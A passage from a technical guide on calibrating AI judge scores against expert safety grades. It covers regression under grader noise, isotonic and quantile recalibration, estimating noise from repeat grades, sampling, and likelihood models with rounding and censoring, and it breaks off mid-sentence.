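To set thresholds by regression, the evaluator fits a least-squares line that predicts judge scores from expert grades. The thresholds are the predicted judge scores at expert grades of 2.5 and 4.5, the boundaries between the experts' categories. The line uses every pair of scores, not only those that cross a threshold, so it varies less from sample to sample than a count of disagreements does. However, noise in the expert grades flattens the line.

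The slope of a least-squares line is

slope = covariance of grade and judge score / variance of grade

In the running example, an expert grade (before rounding) is the true severity plus grader noise, and a judge score is 12 times the true severity plus judge noise. The two noises are independent of each other and of severity, so they add nothing to the covariance, which is 12 times the variance of true severity: 12 × 1.2² = 12 × 1.44 = 17.28. Grader noise does add to the variance of the grades, which is 1.44 + 0.7² = 1.93. The slope is therefore

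17.28 / 1.93 = 12 × (1.44 / 1.93) = 12 × 0.746 = 8.95

The factor 1.44/1.93 is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences in severity. It is below 1 whenever the graders are noisy, which makes the fitted slope too shallow.

The line passes through the averages, a grade of 3 and a judge score of 36. It puts the fail threshold at 36 + 8.95 × 1.5 = 49.4 instead of 54, and the pass threshold at 31.5 instead of 30. With a fail threshold of 49.4, the judge would fail 21.5% of outputs, about twice the 10.6% that truly fail. An output with a true severity of 4.2 is borderline, but its expected score is 50.4, so the judge would fail it more than half the time.

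The regression line correctly predicts the judge's score for an output with a given grade, but a threshold depends on the judge's score at a given true severity. Some outputs get a high grade because a grader overrated them. Outputs graded 6 have an average true severity of only 5.2, so their average judge score is about 63, not 72.

Judge noise scatters the points around the line but doesn't change its slope. A larger calibration set doesn't help, since it only estimates the shallow slope more precisely. Recording whole grades adds about 1/12 to their variance, which lowers the slope slightly further, to roughly 8.6. Extra grades for the same outputs do help. Averaging two experts' grades halves the noise variance and moves the fail threshold to 51.4, and averaging four moves it to 52.6 (both before rounding).

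If the evaluator knows the reliability ratio, they can recover the true slope by dividing the fitted slope by that ratio, which gives 8.95 / 0.746 = 12. Regression calibration replaces each grade with the average true severity of outputs that receive that grade, then fits the line. SIMEX adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the grades, records how the slope changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. All three methods require an estimate of the grader noise, which the evaluator cannot get from one grade per output.

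Dividing by the reliability ratio is exact only for a straight line. When the true relationship is curved, noise can hide its shape. DePalma simulated 400 points along a wave, added noise to the horizontal values and fitted a smooth curve to them. As the noise grew, the wave disappeared. A judge might give similar low scores to all mild outputs and similar high scores to all severe ones, with a steep rise in between. Noisy grades would make this rise look like a gentle slope, which would misplace both thresholds if they lie on the steep part. DePalma notes that regression calibration can also work poorly when the relationship is strongly curved.

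### Recalibrating the judge's scores

Instead of moving the thresholds, an evaluator can convert each judge score into the grade an expert would probably give, then apply the experts' own cut-offs. Some conversion is necessary because judges and experts can use the same scale very differently. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. Workers accepted 61.1% of the 4,501 responses in the test set. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama-3.3-70B, which gave almost every response an 8).

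A judge's ability to rank responses was a poor guide to its acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Qwen agreed with the workers' ordering of pairs of responses about equally often (59.5% and 59.6%, counting ties as half), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. An accurate average score did not ensure an accurate acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points too high on average but accepted 78.4% of them, because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

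Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated the judges with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. It sorts the responses by judge score and averages the human ratings at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower average rating than the one before it, it merges the two groups, repeating until the averages never decrease. The resulting curve converts each judge score into a mean human rating. On tasks not used for the fit, this removed almost all the error in the judges' average scores, but the acceptance rates were still wrong.

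| How the acceptance rate is calculated | Median error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score, cut at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Score shifted to match the workers' average, cut at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Isotonic mean rating, cut at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic probability of acceptance, averaged | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Workers' acceptance rate on other tasks, no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Applying the cut-off to the mean rating fails because mean ratings vary much less than individual ratings. The workers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, but the best judge explained 8.5% of their variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 for its recalibrated scores. The workers' average was 6.97, so most recalibrated scores lay close to the cut-off of 7, and a small shift could move a large share of responses across it.

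The running example has the same problem. The mean expert grade for outputs with judge score *j* is 3 + 0.06 × (*j* − 36), which reaches 4.5 at *j* = 61. With that threshold, the judge fails 7.0% of outputs, half as many as a single expert would. This error comes from noise in the judge's scores, so it is in the opposite direction to the error from regressing judge scores on grades, which comes from noise in the experts' grades.

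The evaluator can avoid this by fitting the isotonic regression to whether each expert accepted the response (1 or 0) instead of to the rating. The regression then converts each judge score into a probability of acceptance, and the average of these probabilities estimates the acceptance rate. A response with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an acceptance, which keeps information that a pass/fail cut-off would discard.

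This corrects the overall fail rate but not the individual verdicts. In the running example, an expert would fail 33% of outputs with a judge score of 54. Averaging such probabilities over all outputs gives the experts' fail rate of 14.0%. To classify a single output, the evaluator still has to choose a probability at which to call it a fail, and choosing 50% gives a threshold of 61 again.

An accurate overall rate also does not show whether the judge is useful. Lyu and Thompson obtained an equally accurate rate by ignoring the judge and using the workers' acceptance rate on other tasks (last row of the table). The judges explain at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, far less than in the running example, where the judge explains 54% of the variance in a single expert's grades. But each response had only one worker rating, so the data cannot show how much of the unexplained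 variance comes from the judges and how much from disagreement among workers.

### Matching the two distributions

Quantile matching avoids the shrinkage that comes from averaging. It converts a judge score into the human score with the same rank in its own distribution, so that a judge score higher than 90% of the judge's scores becomes the human score higher than 90% of the human scores. In symbols, the converted score is

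*g*(*j*) = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(*j*))

where *F*ⱼ(*j*) is the share of judge scores at or below *j*, and *F*ₕ⁻¹ turns that share back into a human score. Educational testers have long used the method to put different exams on one scale.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version of quantile matching that updates after each new human label. They compared it with 16 other calibration methods on five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5, using four main judge models. It ranked first overall. It reduced the median absolute error by 31% relative to the raw scores, to 0.53 points, and brought the distribution of scores closer to the human one than any method outside its own family. The improvement in distribution is partly expected, because the method directly minimizes the distance used in the comparison. Across all the methods, the median rank correlation with human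 scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration, so calibration changed the judges' scales but not how well they separated better outputs from worse ones.

The amount of data mattered less than the rubric. Using only 200 labelled examples typically gave about the same error as using the full set. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. This suggests that an evaluator should calibrate each rubric separately.

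In the running example, experts fail 14.0% of outputs, so quantile matching puts the fail threshold at the score that 14.0% of the judge's scores exceed. This gives 54.3, very close to 54. The last column of the table below shows the effect of doubling the judge's noise from 9 points to 18. All the values assume unlimited data and ignore the rounding of grades within categories.

| Method | Pass threshold | Fail threshold | Fail threshold with doubled judge noise |
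|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's expected score at the boundary | 30.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Fewest disagreements | 28.0 | 60.7 | 79.9 |
| Regression of judge score on grade | 31.5 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Mean grade at each judge score | 27.7 | 61.0 | 82.1 |
| Quantile matching | 29.9 | 54.3 | 60.9 |

Quantile matching works well in the original example because noise widens the spread of the judge's scores and the experts' grades by almost the same proportion, so the two effects nearly cancel. With a noisier judge, they don't cancel, and the threshold rises by more than 6 points even though the curve relating severity to expected score is unchanged. An evaluator cannot detect this from the two distributions alone, because either noise or a steep curve could spread the judge's scores widely.

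The formula also doesn't depend on which grade belongs to which output. Randomly shuffling the expert grades across the calibration set would leave the quantile-matching thresholds unchanged, even though the judge's scores would no longer be related to the grades.

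## Collecting the calibration data and measuring the noise

An errors-in-variables model can correct for noise only if the evaluator knows roughly how large the noise is. One judge score and one expert grade per output are not enough to estimate it, because widely varying grades could mean either that the outputs differ widely in severity or that the experts are inconsistent.

In the running example, with rounding ignored, five figures summarize the scores completely: the mean and variance of the grades, the mean and variance of the judge's scores, and the covariance between the two. A straight-line model has six unknowns: the mean and variance of true severity, the slope and intercept of the line, and the two noise levels. Many combinations of the six therefore reproduce the scores exactly, including these:

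| Grader noise (SD) | Spread of true severity (SD) | Judge points per grade | Judge noise (SD) | Expected judge score at the fail boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 8.95 | 11.6 | 49.4 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 54.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 16.7 | 0 | 61.0 |

Collecting more outputs of the same kind would not narrow the 49.4 to 61.0 range. If severity does not follow a bell curve, the shape of the score distribution provides some extra information, but usually too little to rely on with a few hundred outputs.

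Knowing either noise level is enough to work out the slope and the other noise level. If grader noise is 0.7, true severity must account for 1.93 − 0.49 = 1.44 of the variance in the grades. The slope is then 17.28 / 1.44 = 12, and the remaining scatter in the judge's scores is the judge's own noise.

DePalma treats both noise levels as known from quality-control experiments, where repeat dilution results typically spanned three dilutions and repeat disk results spanned about 6 mm. An AI evaluator has to include such repeats in the calibration study.

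### Choosing the unit

The evaluator first decides what counts as one case, the equivalent of a bacterial strain. It could be a single reply, a conversation or a whole model, but there are almost always too few models to determine a curve. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge against clinicians on 90 conversations with three chatbots. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had psychiatrists grade 360 replies from four models. Counting each model as one case would leave only three points in the first study and four in the second.

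Experts take longer to grade longer units. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians read whole conversations, but limited these to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the time per rating similar.

Outputs that share a prompt or scenario are not fully independent. Bentley and colleagues had 90 conversations from ten simulated users, nine per user, but calculated their intervals as if all 90 were independent. This probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole users instead of single conversations would avoid this.

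### Estimating grader noise from repeat grades

At least two experts should grade a subset of the outputs independently. If they discuss an output before grading it, their grades will agree more than they otherwise would, and the noise will look smaller than it is. They can still train together on other outputs. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study discussed practice ratings for 90 minutes and then worked alone.

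The evaluator should draw the outputs to be regraded at random from all levels of severity, because regrading only the difficult ones would overstate the noise. Rotating the experts also helps. In Bentley and colleagues' study, three of six clinicians rated each conversation, in changing combinations, so one clinician's strictness was less likely to be mistaken for severity in a batch of conversations.

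Two grades of the same output share its true severity, so any difference between them comes from noise and rounding. The variance of the difference is twice the variance of a single grade around the true severity, which gives

variance = sum of squared differences / (2 × number of outputs)

Suppose two experts grade ten outputs from the running example:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
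|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the variance is 12 / 20 = 0.60. Rounding to whole grades contributes about 1/12, or 0.08. That leaves 0.52 for grader noise, a standard deviation of 0.72.

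With ten pairs, the estimate has ten degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the variance runs from 10 × 0.60 / 20.48 = 0.29 to 10 × 0.60 / 3.25 = 1.85, where 20.48 and 3.25 are the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution. After the rounding correction, the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.46 to 1.33.

The next table shows how the interval narrows as the number of pairs increases, assuming the average squared difference stays the same. The last column converts each interval into expected judge scores at the fail boundary, using the running example's values for the other figures.

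| Outputs graded twice | 95% interval for grader noise (SD) | Expected judge score at the fail boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46–1.33 | 51.1–61.0 |
| 50 | 0.58–0.92 | 52.3–59.9 |
| 100 | 0.62–0.85 | 52.7–57.5 |
| 200 | 0.64–0.81 | 53.1–56.3 |

Ten pairs hardly help, since the scores alone already ruled out values above 61.0. Even with 100 pairs, the uncertainty is almost 5 points, so evaluators should include that uncertainty in the fitted model instead of treating the estimate as exact.

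The rounding correction works well only if the noise has a standard deviation of at least about half a grade. The formula also understates noise at the ends of the scale. Graders can't score outputs 2 and 10 below 1, so some of their agreement on those outputs may come from the scale's lower limit.

A second grade can also be used to calculate the slope directly. Because the two experts' noise is independent, the covariance between their grades equals the variance of true severity, 1.44. Dividing the covariance between expert B's grades and the judge's scores (17.28) by 1.44 gives 12, the true slope. Statisticians call a repeat measurement used this way an instrumental variable, and DePalma lists it among the standard corrections for measurement error.

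### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

The formula treats every difference between experts as noise. But some differences would recur even if the same experts graded the same output many times, because the experts interpret the rubric differently or want different things from a chatbot.

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists graded 360 replies to invented mental-health messages on eight 5-point scales. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.27, so differences between replies accounted for only 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings. The correlation was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.09 for how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. These correlations would also be low if the replies were very similar, so they don't show by themselves how much the psychiatrists disagreed.

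On the scale for AI limits, one psychiatrist's ratings averaged 3.82 and another's averaged 2.13. The stricter one gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that the more lenient one gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high rating only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one only required a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

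Both graders applied a consistent standard, but entering their ratings into the formula for grader noise would give a standard deviation of 1.2 from the 1.69-point gap alone.

Graders also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points on replies about ADHD. An evaluator who measures grader noise on mild outputs could therefore underestimate it on the topics where errors matter most.

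Clinicians agreed much more in Bentley and colleagues' study. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also worked for the same company and received feedback between batches. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these factors mattered most.

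Even with the detailed form, clinicians' ratings differed in 229 pairs, and 63 of those combined the best rating with the worst. Under the study's rubric, the most serious problem a clinician finds determines the rating, so overlooking one item can move a conversation from one end of the scale to the other. A bell curve describes errors like these poorly, and an evaluator who looks only at the average squared difference will miss them.

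The most direct way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to have each expert regrade some outputs a few weeks later without seeing the earlier grades. Differences between an expert's own grades are noise, and any extra difference between experts is lasting disagreement. *Skewed Score* gives a regression for such data, with one effect for each grader's overall strictness and another for each combination of grader and output. If each expert grades each output only once, the second effect can't be separated from noise. The paper demonstrates the regression only on simulated data.

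A rating form that allows only one score can create disagreement, because an expert who finds both a 4 and a 5 defensible has to pick one and may pick the other next time. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the effects of this forced choice from careless errors and real differences in interpretation. They propose that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual approach of matching a single label per comment selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

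*BayesJudge* proves a related result for comparisons of two responses. If raters cannot declare a tie, no amount of data will show how often they would have done so. This is a good reason to give expert safety graders a borderline option from the start.

Developers can remove some lasting disagreements by clarifying the rubric. For example, whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI is a policy decision, and stating the policy in one more sentence of the rubric might have removed most of the 1.69-point gap.

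If the developer does not want to choose between stricter and more lenient experts, differences in strictness have to count as grader noise, because a different expert could have graded the output. Measuring these differences takes more than three experts, since three provide only three examples of strictness. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on one safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

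Jafari and colleagues object to averaging experts' incompatible standards because the average may match no expert's judgement. An evaluator who shares this concern can calibrate the judge against each expert separately and see how much the thresholds change.

### Rerunning the judge and rewording its prompt

The evaluator can estimate judge noise with the same formula, using repeated runs on the same outputs. Because runs are cheap, the evaluator can repeat them for the entire calibration set. *RAR^2* (2026), which trains language models on a judge's verdicts, found that estimating the judge's reliability requires at least two verdicts per rubric item. Gains in the trained model's performance levelled off at five verdicts. Going from five to seven required 40% more judge calls and changed performance by at most 0.54%.

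The calibration scores should come from the same procedure as the scores the developer will use later. If the judge will score each new output once, the relevant noise is that of a single run. If it will average five runs, the variance of the noise that changes between runs falls to a fifth.

Reruns measure only how much the judge's answers vary under one fixed prompt, and many judges vary little. In Bentley and colleagues' study, five runs of the same judge agreed with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, but four different judge models agreed with each other at only 0.78. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, reports a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Its test-retest reliability was 1, and would have been 1 even if every score had been wrong.

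For this reason, evaluators should not enter the rerun noise into the model as the judge's whole error. In the running example, a perfectly repeatable judge would appear to have no noise, so its expected score at the fail boundary would be 61 instead of 54, according to the last row of the first table. It is safer to supply the grader noise and let the model estimate the judge's total scatter, which also includes any persistent error.

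Rewording the judge's prompt reveals some of the variation that rerunning the same prompt misses. Zhu proposes having a judge score 210 responses under three wordings of the same instructions. In simulations where the judge always gave a response the same score under the same wording, this design's estimates of the variance between wordings averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But the estimates from individual simulated studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, which is larger than the true value. Three wordings are therefore too few for a useful estimate, and an evaluator could easily test ten or more because additional wordings need no expert grades.

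If rewording the judge's prompt raises every score by 5 points, the old thresholds work only with the old wording. If it raises some scores and lowers others, the scores of individual outputs depend on an arbitrary choice of words, and using the same prompt every time does not remove that error.

The same approach works for other changes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) borrow a method factories use to check measuring instruments. They swap the order of two answers, make the rubric stricter or ask for evidence first, then separate the effects of the item, the judge and the change.

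### Why internal consistency does not measure the judge

It is tempting to skip the repeats and calculate a reliability coefficient from a single run. KR-20, a standard choice for yes-or-no checklists, measures how strongly the items on a checklist go together:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

K is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and the coefficient is 0. If responses that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the totals vary more and the coefficient rises.

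Zhu tested whether KR-20 measures a judge's accuracy. He constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that he knew the correct verdict on every checklist item in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers against ten-item checklists, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, even though the judge got 4.7% of verdicts wrong.

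The close match is partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in certain responses and questions, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the responses differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 was 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of responses, and 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on a more uniform set.

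Zhu criticizes *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for concluding that models with a reliability under 0.7 are unfit to judge, because that reliability also depends on the responses being scored. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the evaluator would know which items to rewrite.

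### Sampling fresh outputs to the same prompt

A chatbot can give a harmless reply to a prompt on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation between answers to the same question prediction noise, and variation due to the choice of questions data noise. The two add up:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance between prompt averages

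In a calibration study, variation between prompts and variation between replies to the same prompt are both part of the spread of true severity, not judge or grader noise, because each fresh reply has its own severity. Suppose that, of the 1.44 variance in the running example, 0.94 lies between prompts and 0.50 between replies to the same prompt. An evaluator who had the judge score two fresh replies per prompt, and treated them as two runs on one reply, would estimate the judge's noise variance as 81 + 144 × 0.50 = 153, a standard deviation of 12.4 points instead of 9. The same mistake with expert grades would raise the estimate of grader noise from 0.7 to 1.0. Measuring noise therefore requires scoring or grading exactly the same text more than once.

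New prompts are generally better than fresh replies to old prompts for setting thresholds, because they cover more kinds of behaviour. Fresh replies are useful when only a few prompts produce severe outputs, and necessary if the developer wants to know how often a model fails on a given prompt.

### How many outputs and how many repeats

American guidelines for the antibiotic tests recommend at least 500 strains, according to DePalma, though several recent studies used 83 to 203. In the running example, a random sample of 500 outputs would contain about 53 true fails.

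Studies of human evaluation disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons of two models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of several systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

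Some evaluators need a dependable average for every item. *PainterBench* (2026), which collects human ratings of drawings by AI models, aims for an average with a reliability of at least 0.75. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the number of raters needed is

*k* = 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r*, rounded up

The project estimated *r* from a pilot with 30 drawings. To be safe, it used the lower end of the confidence interval, which led to 12 raters per drawing. With the correlation of 0.41 between clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' data, the rule gives 5 raters. With Jafari and colleagues' pooled figure of 0.27, it gives 9 raters, or 4,500 grades for 500 outputs.

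An evaluator who knows the noise level can fit an errors-in-variables model to single noisy grades instead of dependable averages, so most outputs need only one grade. If experts grade 500 outputs once and 100 of those a second time, for a total of 600 grades, the evaluator can fit the curve to all 500 outputs and use the 100 pairs to estimate the noise about as precisely as in the table above. Having six experts grade 100 outputs would also take 600 grades and would measure the noise more precisely, but the sample would include only about 11 true fails.

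### Oversampling borderline outputs

Outputs far from a threshold reveal little about where it should be, and most outputs of a well-behaved model are clear passes. The evaluator can use the judge to find more informative ones. Suppose that a judge has scored 10,000 outputs of such a model, and the experts have time for 500:

| Judge score | Outputs | Graded by experts | Weight | Failed by experts |
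|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 9,000 | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| 20–65 | 800 | 250 | 3.2 | 50 |
| Above 65 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 90 |

A random sample of 500 would have included only about 40 outputs from the middle band and 10 from the top. Each graded output's weight is the number of outputs it represents. The weighted failure rate is (50 × 3.2 + 90 × 2) / 10,000, or 3.4%, whereas the unweighted rate would be 140 out of 500, or 28%.

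The thresholds also depend on the weights. DePalma's model treats the strains as a random sample of those a hospital would see. It uses them to estimate the spread of true concentrations, which determines how much each possible misclassification counts. If the evaluator discarded the weights, the model would set thresholds for a population with far too many borderline outputs.

Some outputs selected by judge score fall in the middle band only because of noise. Rerunning the judge on all the selected outputs and calibrating on the new scores removes the part of this problem that comes from run-to-run noise.

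The lowest band still needs a substantial share of the expert grades, because it contains any harmful outputs that the judge missed completely. If experts find no failures among 150 outputs, the failure rate could still be as high as 2%. In a band of 9,000 outputs, that would mean 180 undetected failures, more than half as many as the 340 estimated from the other two bands.

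## Modelling noise, rounding and the three categories

Once the evaluator knows roughly how noisy the experts are, they can fit a statistical model to every pair of scores in the calibration set. The model uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed expert grade and judge score if the output had a given true severity. Fitting the model gives more weight to severities, and to curves relating severity to judge score, that make the observed scores more probable.

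### The likelihood of one output

DePalma and Craig describe each antibiotic test in one line. Carried over to an AI evaluation in which both scores round to the nearest whole number, the lines are:

expert grade = round(true severity + grader noise)

judge score = round(*g*(true severity) + judge noise)

The link function *g* converts true severity into the judge's expected score. In the running example, it multiplies severity by 12. We assume both noises are normally distributed with mean zero. Quality-control studies support this assumption for the two antibiotic tests, but an AI evaluator has to check it against repeat grades.

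An expert writes down a 4 whenever severity plus noise lands between 3.5 and 4.5. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For an output with a true severity of 3.8, the probability of a 4 is

Φ((4.5 − 3.8) / 0.7) − Φ((3.5 − 3.8) / 0.7) = 0.841 − 0.334 = 0.507

The judge's expected score for the same output is 12 × 3.8 = 45.6. It returns 47 when its score before rounding lands between 46.5 and 47.5, which has a probability of

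Φ((47.5 − 45.6) / 9) − Φ((46.5 − 45.6) / 9) = 0.584 − 0.540 = 0.044

The probability of the judge's score, 0.044, is much smaller than that of the expert's, 0.507, because the judge has 101 possible scores and the expert has seven. Under conditional independence, the likelihood of the pair is the product of the two probabilities, about 0.022.

In practice nobody knows that the severity is 3.8, so the model repeats the calculation for every possible severity:

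| Supposed severity | Probability of grade 4 | Probability of judge score 47 | Likelihood | Probability of "borderline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.221 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 3.4 | 0.385 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.84 |
| 3.8 | 0.507 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.81 |
| 4.2 | 0.507 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.66 |
| 5.0 | 0.221 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.24 |

Only the comparison between rows matters. The two scores are more than four times as likely if the severity is 3.8 than if it is 3.0. If the outputs are independent, the likelihood of the whole calibration set is the product of their likelihoods.

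### Storing categories instead of grades

Some evaluations record only whether the expert chose pass, borderline or fail. "Borderline" covers grades 3 and 4, so its interval runs from 2.5 to 4.5. This raises the expert's factor at a severity of 3.8 from 0.507 to 0.81. Despite the larger factor, "borderline" gives less information about severity than a grade of 4, because a grade of 4 is more than twice as probable at a severity of 3.8 as at 3.0, while "borderline" is almost equally probable at both (last column of the table).

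Recording only the category loses more information at the severe end, because "fail" has no upper limit. Suppose the judge scored two outputs at 70 each, and experts graded one a 5 and the other a 7. Allowing for the spread of severity in the running example, the model would estimate their severities at 5.0 and 5.9. If the records said only "fail", it would estimate both at 5.2, and the records would provide less evidence of how the judge's score rises with severity among serious failures.

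Categories also hide noise, because experts can give different grades that fall in the same category. In the previous section, two experts graded ten outputs, and their grades differed on six but their categories on only three. Categories also don't show whether the experts were one grade apart or two. Developers who plan to report only three categories should therefore still store the original grades, which also let them move the category boundaries later.

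### Rounding up and the ends of the scale

If graders always rounded up, as the dilution test does, anything above 3 would become a 4. The probability of a 4 at a severity of 3.8 would then be

Φ((4 − 3.8) / 0.7) − Φ((3 − 3.8) / 0.7) = 0.486

That is close to the earlier 0.507, but the probability of a score of 5 or higher, which is a fail, rises from 16% to 39%. The severity above which experts would fail most outputs drops from 4.5 to 4.0, and the judge's expected score at that boundary drops from 54 to 48.

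An evaluator who wrongly assumed ordinary rounding would still get 48. The model would place every severity half a grade too high and shift the curve by the same amount, so the two errors would cancel. The rounding rule matters if some graders round up and others don't, or if the developer defines a fail by true severity instead of by the experts' grades. DePalma and Craig distinguish cut-offs for the dilution reading from cut-offs for the true concentration. They set the true-concentration cut-offs half a doubling step lower to allow for the upward rounding.

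The lowest and highest scores on a scale each cover an unlimited range, which statisticians call censoring. An expert who finds an output far worse than a typical 7 still has to give it a 7. The probability of a 7 is therefore the probability that the unrounded grade is above 6.5, and the probability of a 1 is the probability that it is below 1.5. For an output with a true severity of 1, the probability of a grade of 1 is Φ(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.76. Treating that grade as the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 would give 0.52. About 14% of expert grades in the running example are 1s, so the difference is worth modelling. The same correction applies to judge scores of 0 and 100. Without it, the curve looks flatter near the ends than it is.

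Antibiotic tests have the same problem, because laboratories try only a fixed range of concentrations and a clear zone can't be smaller than the disk. DePalma and Craig analysed 948 strains tested with ertapenem, where the dilution results stopped at −4 and 3 on the logarithmic scale. The cut-offs were at −1 and 1, far enough away that censoring should not have affected them. Grading scales for AI outputs are usually shorter. On the scale from 1 to 7, the lowest grade ends at 1.5 and the pass boundary is already at 2.5. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, recommends that researchers with short scales and many scores at the ends also fit an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the scores.

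### When the steps between grades are uneven

So far, each grade between the lowest and highest has covered an equal range of severity, but grades defined in words may cover unequal ranges. If a 4 means "unhelpful to a person in distress" and a 5 means "could contribute to serious injury", experts may give a 4 to a wide range of severities because there is no grade between the two.

The graded response model, which comes from educational testing, estimates where each grade begins. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies it to LLM judges. The probability that a judge gives an output a score of at least *k* is

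P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ)))

In this formula, *θ* is the output's true quality, *β*ₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of *k* or more, and *α* is larger for a less noisy judge. The probability of a score of exactly *k* is the probability of at least *k* minus the probability of at least *k* + 1.

The noise in this model follows a logistic distribution, which has almost the same shape as a normal one. With the same grade limits and noise level as in the running example, the probability of grade 4 at a severity of 3.8 is 0.545, compared with 0.507 before. More importantly, the data determine the grade limits in this model, unlike in the antibiotic model.

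With this flexibility, the data cannot determine the unit of measurement, because stretching the quality scale and all the cut points together, while reducing *α* to match, leaves every probability unchanged. The paper sets the unit by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who wants to keep the experts' scale could instead hold the two category boundaries at 2.5 and 4.5 and estimate the remaining cut points.

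Each cut point also needs enough scores on both sides of it. The paper gives the example of a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, which provides no data for placing the cut points below 3. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 would need 100 cut points, far too many to estimate from a few hundred outputs. For such a judge, an evaluator could combine estimated cut points for the experts with a smooth curve for the judge. If the judge also uses a scale of 1 to 5, cut points suit both the experts and the judge.

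### When outputs differ in kind

Severity may be the wrong way to describe an output. A chatbot either gave a suicidal user a working crisis number or it did not, and an expert who overlooks the number will reach the opposite verdict. Some ratings in Bentley and colleagues' study differed this widely, but if the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 grades, an expert would fail an output with a severity of 1.5 only about once in 100,000 gradings.

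A model with discrete true categories handles these errors easily. *BayesJudge* compares pairs of responses, and the true verdict is that the first is better, that they tie or that the second is better. Each human rater has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true verdict and a column for each label the rater might give. The entries are probabilities, and each row adds up to 1. The probability of a label is

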